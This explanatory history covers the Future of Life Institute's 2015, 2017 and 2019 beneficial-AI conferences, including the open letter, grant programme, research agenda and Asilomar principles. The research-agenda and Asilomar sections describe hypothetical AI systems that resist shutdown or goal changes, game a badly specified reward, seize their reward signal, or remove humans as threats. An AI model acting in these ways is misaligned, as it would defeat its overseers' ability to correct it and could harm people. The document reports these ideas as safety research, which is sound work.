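# The Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI Conferences: Puerto Rico 2015, Asilomar 2017 and Beneficial AGI 2019

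## The Future of Life Institute and how its conferences were run

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2015 and 2019 it held three invitation-only conferences on how to make AI beneficial. The first was held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015 and led to an open letter and a grants programme. The second was held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference ground on the Californian coast, after which the 23 Asilomar AI Principles are named. FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for the third, which discussed what people should want from machines as capable as themselves.

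FLI has five founders: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a researcher at Tufts University; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; and Victoria Krakovna, then a doctoral student in Boston. According to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, 2017), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had worked together on a 2011 conference of the Foundational Questions Institute. By 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That autumn Tallinn and Tegmark met Krakovna at a Boston group house where many residents shared the concern. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did much of the planning for the first conference. She guessed that without this community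 there might have been no conference in January 2015. CFAR published her guess in a document about its own impact, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

CFAR dates FLI's founding to March 2014, but the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* dates it to May, the month of the launch event at MIT. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, describes the event, a panel discussion moderated by the actor Alan Alda on synthetic biology, personal genetics, automation, autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI. FLI put the video and a transcript online. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, all five founders still sit on the board.

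### The subject before 2015

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. Writers on the subject call the runaway version an "intelligence explosion" or a "singularity".

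Value alignment is the task of giving an AI system goals and behaviour that accord with human values. Tallinn explained why this is hard in a talk at the 2015 conference, using an example from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. If you tell a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible, the passengers will arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters behind them. Adding a speed limit hardly helps, because the car will still accelerate and brake as violently as it can. The instruction doesn't mention acceleration, and a system that optimises hard for one thing will tend to push whatever its instructions leave out to an extreme.

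Professional AI researchers had examined the long-term questions once before and were largely unpersuaded by the fears. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. One subgroup studied the long-term fears, another studied nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and a third studied law and ethics.

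Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel showed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The long-term subgroup suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Members still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI has its roots in this panel, according to Horvitz (2014) in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

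The AAAI panel also met at Asilomar, in February 2009, eight years before FLI did. It met there partly because molecular biologists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman drew only a limited parallel, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research to address an urgent problem, whereas AI had progressed slowly enough to disappoint its researchers.

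The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed case for worrying about advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was considering whether to fund the field, summarized the argument in its overview *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). AI could go quickly from human-level to far beyond it, so the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. It would not necessarily have humane goals, and might care only about computing the digits of pi. Nearly any goal would give it reason to gather resources and remove threats, and human beings are both a resource and a possible threat. It could therefore cause human extinction without any malice.

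GiveWell called the argument highly speculative and listed ways it could fail. The argument depends on a system that acts as an agent across a very wide range of domains, but useful narrower AI might come first and change the situation. It also depends on AI improving quickly, whereas chess programs took decades to go from the level of strong human players to beating everyone. GiveWell still thought the risk plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to justify preparation.

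Well-known figures then brought the worry to the public. In May 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published the article *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent. They warned that success in creating AI could be the last big event in human history, and complained of "little serious research" on the question outside four non-profit institutes, one of which was FLI. Tegmark launched FLI that same month to address the problem, and Wilczek sat on the launch panel. In October, Elon Musk said at an MIT symposium that intelligent machines could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*).

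Conn (2015), writing for FLI in *The AI Wars*, held that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015. Tallinn recalled that almost no influential people had paid attention to the arguments when he first took them up around 2009. Both had an interest in a story of neglect followed by a breakthrough, but GiveWell, which had talked to several senior computer scientists, also found that the mainstream of the field had given the subject limited attention. The small budgets of the groups working on the problem also suggest neglect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the few working on it full time, took in about $1.24 million in 2014, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of around $1 million for 2013.

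I would not put all of this down to a taboo, though, if "taboo" means that researchers refused to think about the matter.

The AAAI panel had considered the long-term fears and judged them improbable. The conversation went no further partly because of who was raising them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk at the 2015 conference, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

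Selman also described a change of mood since then among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, and gave technical reasons for it. Machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort, so older planning and reasoning methods could finally use real sights and sounds. Neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that many researchers had abandoned, became successful once they had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Companies were investing on a scale new to the field. More researchers were taking human-level AI seriously, but Selman saw no consensus on what to do about it.

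### A shared design

In *Life 3.0*, as quoted by SuperSummary, Tegmark says he wanted FLI's first conference to move the conversation "from worrying to working", that is, from debate over how much to fear AI to research that people could start immediately.

Attendance was by invitation. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), for instance, described one researcher at the Puerto Rico conference as an "invited participant". FLI's caption to the 2015 group photograph lists about 80 people, and its list for 2017 has more than 150. Speakers included academics, company researchers and people from other professions. One Asilomar panel on law included Kent Walker, Google's general counsel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; the legal scholar Ryan Calo; and Kate Crawford of Microsoft and MIT.

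The conference schedules left a lot of time for informal discussion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), a typical session in San Juan lasted three hours, with a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion. Participants had lunch and more than two hours of "free play/breakout sessions on the beach" between the morning and late-afternoon sessions. The Asilomar schedule included two hours for breakouts, and the 2019 programme left about three hours after lunch for optional breakouts and free time.

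From 2017, a workshop of about two days preceded the main conference. At Asilomar, it was for researchers who had received FLI grants after the first meeting, and they presented their progress on problems such as value learning and verification (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). The 2019 workshop mixed technical talks with group work on long-term goals and on scenarios for how AGI might arrive (Gronlund, 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*).

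| Conference | Dates and place | Format | Confidentiality | Funders FLI names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puerto Rico 2015 | 2–5 January, San Juan | Conference only | No press; Chatham House Rule | Jaan Tallinn, FLI, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| Asilomar 2017 | 3–8 January, California | Workshop for grant recipients, then conference | "FrieNDA" | Alexander Tamas, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy Project, Center for Brains, Minds and Machines |
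| Beneficial AGI 2019 | 2–7 January, Puerto Rico | Technical workshop, then conference | "FrieNDA" | None named |

The organisers, funders and guests overlapped heavily. Tallinn and two organisations he had co-founded supported the 2015 meeting. He had also invested in DeepMind, the London AI company, and joined its board. DeepMind's three founders sat on the eleven-person scientific organising committee, and Tallinn called the company "instrumental" in organising the event. Tamas, Musk and Tallinn funded the 2017 conference and attended it. The 2017 organising committee had seven members, none of them from DeepMind, and for 2019 FLI listed only its own organisers.

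### Confidentiality and the public record

FLI admitted no journalists to the 2015 conference and invoked the Chatham House Rule. That rule normally lets participants use what they hear as long as they don't say who said it, but FLI's stricter version required the speaker's permission to share any talk or statement. For the 2017 and 2019 conferences, FLI relied on a "FrieNDA", a play on "friend" and "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), and posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval.

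Most speakers posted their talks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), and the San Juan programme links to slides or a text for 13 of the 17. The four exceptions are Calo, Musk, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis and the law professor David Vladeck. The 2015 programme has no video, so outsiders have no record of the panel discussions. The record for Asilomar is much fuller. FLI's YouTube channel has video of nearly every talk and panel at the main conference, though the workshop before it is preserved mainly as slides.

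For 2019 there is video of most of the main conference but none of the workshop, though several workshop speakers released slides. The most important gap is the four-way debate on the best scenario for AGI's emergence and early use, for which FLI lists no recording. That debate was about as close to the subject of the whole meeting as a session could get. None of the three programmes links to recordings of the breakout sessions.

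FLI said it held the 2015 conference behind closed doors to allow "candid and constructive discussions". A general counsel on a liability panel, as Walker was in San Juan, has good reason to say less in front of reporters, and academics who regarded talk of superintelligence as hype had reputations to consider. Tallinn told the audience that press interest could draw useful people into the subject but could also feed public hysteria and damage trust between AI researchers and the people worried about safety.

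Some of the people FLI most needed did come. Five members of the sceptical AAAI panel appear in the 2015 photograph, and eight are on the list for 2017. Horvitz served on the organising committee for both conferences. This is only modest evidence that secrecy helped, since individual members may not have shared the panel's collective view, and nobody knows how many would have turned down an open meeting.

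GiveWell staff attended the 2015 conference as part of a search for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. In its overview, GiveWell reported that the arguments its staff had seen were largely unconvincing. It referred readers who wanted to judge for themselves to a discussion of Bostrom's book on the website Edge.org, but they could not check what the sceptics had said in San Juan.

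Outsiders also cannot tell how FLI chose its guests. It published their names and biographies, which is more than many private meetings do, but its conference pages give no criteria for an invitation and no list of people who declined. It is therefore hard to treat agreement among the participants as agreement in the field. FLI could have disclosed more while keeping its discussions private. The AAAI panel had also deliberated in private, but within six months of its Asilomar meeting its chairs had published a summary of where the members were sceptical and what some of them wanted to study further, without attributing views to named members.

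## Puerto Rico 2015: the open letter and the first AI safety grants

The guests in San Juan included several leading AI developers and several people worried about the technology's consequences. Some, such as Russell, were both. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Ilya Sutskever was a research scientist at Google, working on neural networks. Bostrom came from Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded. Musk gave a talk. The economists included Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Robin Hanson of George Mason University. The lawyers included Calo, Walker and Vladeck. Vladeck had recently run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

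A few guests were students. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of participants' biographies, lists Paul Christiano as a doctoral student at Berkeley with a blog on AI and philanthropy, and Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt as graduate students at MIT and Stanford. All three soon did work funded by the grants that followed the conference.

### Four themes and a poll

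After a morning of overview talks, each of four themes had its own session. The economics session covered how to benefit from AI without harming workers too much. One speaker, Michael Osborne of Oxford, had co-written a 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda that accompanied the open letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked how people might flourish if they no longer needed to work. Aristocrats in antiquity lived that way, as do many citizens of Qatar today. But unemployment tends to bring unhappiness and isolation, so they also called for research on policies and norms that could prevent this.

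The next morning's session covered whether human-level AI would come, when, and how. Engineers might design it or copy a human brain in software. Hassabis spoke, along with Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics to the afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke on the intelligence explosion. Legg and Yudkowsky joined them on the panel, as did Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who had argued in 1993 that superhuman AI would end "the human era".

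The last session was on law and ethics. In its programme, the Future of Life Institute illustrated the liability problem by joking that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the US, carmakers would get 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. Families of people killed by a self-driving car know whom to sue, but carmakers get no thanks for the lives saved because those people never find out. Speakers and panellists also discussed criminal uses of AI and its use in weapons and finance.

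FLI asked the AI researchers at the conference by what year human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. The median answer was 2045, but some guessed hundreds of years or more, according to FLI's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. FLI's *AI FAQ* (2015) states less precisely that most of the researchers put the odds of human-level AI this century above 50%. Neither account gives the number of respondents. Many of the 80 or so participants were not AI researchers, so the sample was probably a few dozen at most.

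The result was ordinary for its time. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists seven surveys in which the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. Some forecasts made in late 2026 are further from the poll's result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a harder test than human-level ability, and the date is 17 years or more before the San Juan median. These forecasts come from a group known for expecting fast progress.

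### A letter that was easy to sign

FLI released its open letter on 11 January, six days after the conference ended. FLI's founders and Russell initiated the letter, and the text had already circulated in San Juan, according to a participant's note published by the Future of Humanity Institute.

The letter is short and mild. Its signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily and that the field has mostly worked on techniques that can serve any purpose. They recommend more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They don't call for a pause, a law or any limit on research. The text printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions "potential pitfalls" but doesn't use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence".

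The letter had just over 70 signatures on the day of its release, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Most of the people CSER named had been in San Juan. The number of signatures later passed 8,000, and the counter on FLI's page now shows 11,251. The later names on FLI's list include the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, none of whom appears among the conference participants. Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also signed.

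These names showed that research on keeping AI beneficial had become respectable, which was much of what FLI wanted. They are weaker evidence of what the signatories believed, because people who expected superintelligence within decades could sign alongside people who thought it absurd but wanted safer self-driving cars. FLI argued on its page about AI myths that people could support a modest investment in safety research without thinking the risks were high.

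### The research agenda

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the agenda with comments from many of the participants. Its computer science part has four headings. The first is verification ("Did I build the system right?"), which means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, which gave them a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI is harder to verify because designers only partly know the environment a robot will act in, and because a system that learns will depend on data they have not seen.

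A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with a perfect proof, a system can behave badly, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be wrong. The agenda covers such failures under validity ("Did I build the right system?").

The example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. If the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it, a robot that cleans it once and stops collects 100 grams, while a robot that keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again collects 1,000 grams in ten rounds. The best policy under the instructions is therefore to keep dumping and cleaning forever. The robot would be working as instructed, and a proof that it maximises the dirt it collects would be correct. The designer's mistake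 was to specify collecting dirt instead of a clean floor. Proofs cannot catch such mistakes in general, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check the specification against.

Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Control is about what people can do once the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Russell and colleagues suggested automated vehicles as a test-bed, since engineers must work out when and how a car should hand control back to its driver.

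The agenda then applies the same four headings to the long term, when machines may be much more capable. The vacuum cleaner exploits a bad measure of success, but a very capable system that learns from rewards might manipulate or seize the reward signal itself. Writing down human values in full would not solve the problem. Nobody can yet turn even a body of law into a goal for a machine, and a literal version would work badly, because legislators assume that the people applying the law share a background of values. A system might instead learn what people want by watching what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that this method assumes the person observed is rational or nearly so.

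Another long-term problem is that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. It has the same reason to resist changes to its goals. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and Russell and colleagues thought it might be possible to design one. They also noted that a machine that rewrites itself would ideally prove that its successor is safe, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from proving in the obvious way that a similar system is accurate.

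Russell and colleagues justified starting this work in 2015 by arguing that few researchers could confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Even a small chance, they argued, justified a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The analogy supports spending something but doesn't settle how much, because nobody had figures for AI comparable to insurers' estimates of how often houses burn down.

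### Robot uprisings and the charge of being "anti-AI"

Journalists quickly turned the story into one about killer machines. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* appeared within days of the letter, although the article itself explained that FLI did not want to halt AI research. In July, the Oxford Martin School's news story on the grants, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, had a similar contrast between headline and text. Tegmark complained that the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues. In its FAQ, FLI said it was uncertain whether AI would turn out more like the internet, with small risks, or more like nuclear technology, with enormous ones.

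However, FLI also used alarming language itself. That same January, its invitation to apply for grants repeated the "last event in human history" warning from Hawking and Tegmark's 2014 article, with the qualification "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". This was much closer to the headlines than anything in the letter, so FLI was taking a more alarming tone with potential grant holders than with AI researchers.

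Some critics called the agenda and the worries behind it "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues replied that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They argued that more capable AI will affect society more, so AI researchers have a duty to make sure that the effect is good, and they believed that this was possible. The group's membership also counts against the charge. When Russell mentioned in his San Juan talk that people took supporters of safety research for technophobes who knew little about AI, the audience, which included the founders of DeepMind, laughed loudly.

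### Musk's gift and the competition

Musk gave FLI $10 million for a global research programme, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Musk attributed the decision to the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI gives the same account. The letter probably does explain the timing, but Musk needed little persuading. He had warned about AI in public the previous autumn, was already an adviser to CSER, and had spoken at the conference.

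FLI opened a competition for about $6 million of the money. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited research teams to apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and offered up to $1.5 million for a new centre on AI policy. Projects had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially.

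Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winning projects and about $7 million in planned awards, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million, possibly because the earlier figure was only planned.

About a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy centre. At the low end, AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310, enough for a part-time researcher for a year, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015). Three teams worked on learning human preferences from behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions to people. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, wanted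 AI to behave cautiously when it meets something its designers never anticipated.

At least eight of the grant holders had been in San Juan: Russell, Dietterich, Christiano, Evans, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Heather Roff and Francesca Rossi. Some overlap was unavoidable in such a small field, and the expert review offered some protection against favouritism. Still, before several of them won grants, the guests had commented on the agenda that defined what FLI would fund.

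Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker founded by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, provided $1,186,000 of the total. FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it hard to spend the full amount unless every project ran for three years, because shorter projects would use none of the third year's share. Open Philanthropy helped to restructure some budgets and paid for promising proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

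Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimates had led them to expect. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing because such a small grant hardly justified the work of writing a long proposal. Some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might partly explain these withdrawals, and might also be part of the reason that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. This was a serious gap because deep learning became the basis of the most capable AI systems.

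### Open Philanthropy's review

The best available evaluation of the programme is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half after the projects began. It is not independent. Open Philanthropy co-funded the programme, and the judgements of individual projects came largely from Dewey, who had co-written the research agenda and helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy's staff. FLI staff also read the review before publication. Dewey had little confidence in his ratings because nobody had examined the projects in depth.

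By FLI's count, the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, though the workshop count includes those in which a grant holder merely took part.

Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Dewey was less positive about six projects on policy and strategy, which Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded. Eight more grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and these recipients might well have done similar work anyway.

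About eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding cutoff until Open Philanthropy added money. Judging by the projects' own first-year reports, six of these went fairly well and two made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy also had some influence through one of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel and later co-founded Anthropic. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

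Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. This may be connected to another concern in the review. Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that researchers would present work they were going to do anyway as safety research, and a grant too small to pay for one student is easier to attach to an existing project than to use for starting a new one. Open Philanthropy did not report in the review how many projects, if any, fitted that description. As a co-funder, it had little reason to exaggerate such problems, so its criticisms are more credible than its praise.

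The programme may have done more good indirectly. An official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a US military research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. The NSF case matters because FLI had told applicants that projects well suited to its own grants would generally be poor candidates for NSF funding. If public agencies began to support such work, the field would no longer depend on a few private donors.

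### The letter on autonomous weapons

The January agenda had treated autonomous weapons as a subject for study, including whether a ban could be enforced and whether "autonomy" could be defined precisely enough for one. By 28 July FLI had taken a side, publishing a second open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell presented the letter at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, LeCun, Horvitz and the linguist Noam Chomsky, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

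FLI argued that such weapons suit assassins and oppressive governments, and that if one major military power developed them, the others would almost certainly follow. The weapons would become cheap and widespread, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". This was a demand for government action. The January letter had avoided such demands, but FLI would make them again in 2023 and 2025. In September 2026, by FLI's account, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

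## Asilomar 2017: how the 23 principles were written and what became of them

The Asilomar conference was about twice the size of the first one, and more of its guests ran large organisations. Google's co-founder Larry Page attended, as did Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei represented OpenAI, a laboratory founded after the San Juan meeting. Hassabis returned. LeCun, of Facebook, and Bengio had signed the 2015 letter without attending the first conference, but they came to this one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed what makes people happy. Conn also lists Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, two critics of the technology industry, along with Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch.

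The blogger Scott Alexander shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. His Slate Star Codex post, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, is the fullest account by a guest, though it seldom identifies speakers because conference policy discouraged that.

### The precedent of 1975

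The venue invited comparison with a well-known earlier meeting there on the safety of genetic engineering. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed putting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a human gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about the hazards, and in 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments. About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on conditions for lifting it. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

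*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) tells this history to argue that FLI copied a bad model. Berg himself thought the model worked only under certain conditions. He wanted publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public early on, and warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000 had similarly concluded that commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists governing themselves in genetics.

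By that standard, AI was already a poor candidate in 2017. Google, Facebook and other companies employed many of its leading researchers, and no public agency could impose conditions on the whole field by threatening to withdraw its grants.

### What the guests discussed

Most of the economists at the meeting thought that technology was already putting people out of work, according to Alexander. One of them used horses to explain why earlier inventions might be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. The number of horses rose after the stirrup made them more useful, and rose even after the railway took over long journeys, but it fell after the car. A pessimist could therefore accept that the sewing machine did workers no lasting harm and still expect AI to reduce the demand for workers, as the car did for horses.

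Participants discussed a possible way to keep a machine from resisting being switched off. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximize its reward, but the proposed system would treat reward as evidence about a goal it is uncertain of. Suppose it assigns a plan a 60% chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming them by 20. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of −2. If people can tell whether the plan is harmful, and will switch the system off if it is, the expected value rises to 6, so the system has a reason not to disable the switch.

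The argument depends on people knowing better than the machine, and on the machine having a reasonable model of what people want. Alexander pointed out that people don't have neat utility functions, so a system built on the assumption that they do could predict behaviour well and still get morality badly wrong. The technical participants thought the approach was possible but would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning from scratch.

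The best-known session was the panel on superintelligence, which Tegmark moderated. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists nine panellists: Musk, Russell, the futurist and Google engineer Ray Kurzweil, Hassabis, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. They discussed what would probably happen if people built human-level AGI, and what they would like to happen. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, recalled two remarks in particular in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). In his paraphrase, Kurzweil said that even perfect AI would leave a social and political problem of guarding against abuse of its power, and Harris made the same point by imagining that God had dropped a perfect AI on us that day.

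LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who doubted that superintelligence was a pressing danger, were on that morning's panel about human-level AI instead, so the nine people who spoke in the afternoon mostly took the prospect seriously.

### From a long list to 23 principles

FLI's organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlaps. Before the conference they surveyed the guests for improvements and additions, then revised the list significantly.

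At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, reworded others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all attendees on every version. It kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

Lin said he signed because of this method. Stanford, the engineering association IEEE and the White House had already published their own proposals, and he saw FLI's list as something like a meta-analysis of them. Alexander described most of the principles as "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them over lunch. The moderator at his own table led a clear and reasonable discussion, but elsewhere some guests rolled their eyes, and others, he heard, "did everything short of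 come to blows".

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is dated 11 August 2017, but the principles came out in January. CSER (2017) reported that more than 1,500 people had signed them by the end of that month.

### What the principles leave open

The first five principles concern research, including its funding and the relations between researchers and policymakers. The next 13, on ethics and values, range from safety and privacy to shared prosperity and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of FLI's second open letter of 2015. The last five concern the longer term. Nearly all are worded as what people "should" do, and "must" appears in only three, on personal liberty, catastrophic risks and self-improving systems.

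Principle 5, on race avoidance, is that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". As Alexander described the problem, if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, a team that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't. Both may therefore skip the tests, even if each would prefer that both did them. Cooperation would solve this, but the principle doesn't specify the safety standards, who would check compliance, or what a team should do when a rival refuses to cooperate.

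Lin doubted that AI had the professional culture for it. Doctors and architects have required training, licences and codes of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code can work on AI. Governments would also have to deal with each other. The guests, mostly Americans and Europeans, realised that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu was one of the few exceptions on the programme.

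Under principle 10, on value alignment, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values "throughout their operation". This is a demanding standard, since researchers had no way to give that assurance in 2017. It is also unclear whose values count. Lin told Gizmodo that the guests had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were. A system perfectly aligned with the wrong values could be a terrible weapon. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wanted the principle to be broader, because alignment matters just as much when a person works closely with the system and makes the final decision.

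Principle 19, "capability caution", is that people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do, because there is no consensus. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles and agreed with this one as a scientist, because he opposed any unjustified assumptions. "Yet this principle bothers me," he told FLI. He took it to suggest that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, a concern he thought would distract from job losses and from terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed, and saw the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

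Neither reading follows from the text. A person can avoid assuming that AI capabilities have an upper limit without assuming that they have none, or that AI will reach any given level soon.

Principle 21, on risks, seems more exact, since it requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin objected that a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe could distort the calculation, and suggested a probability of 0.000001%. At that probability, a disaster that would kill all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 has an expected toll of 75 deaths, which would hardly distort it. The expected toll becomes enormous only if the calculation includes all the people who might live in the future. The principle doesn't specify whether to include them, although the answer could change the appropriate budget by many orders of magnitude.

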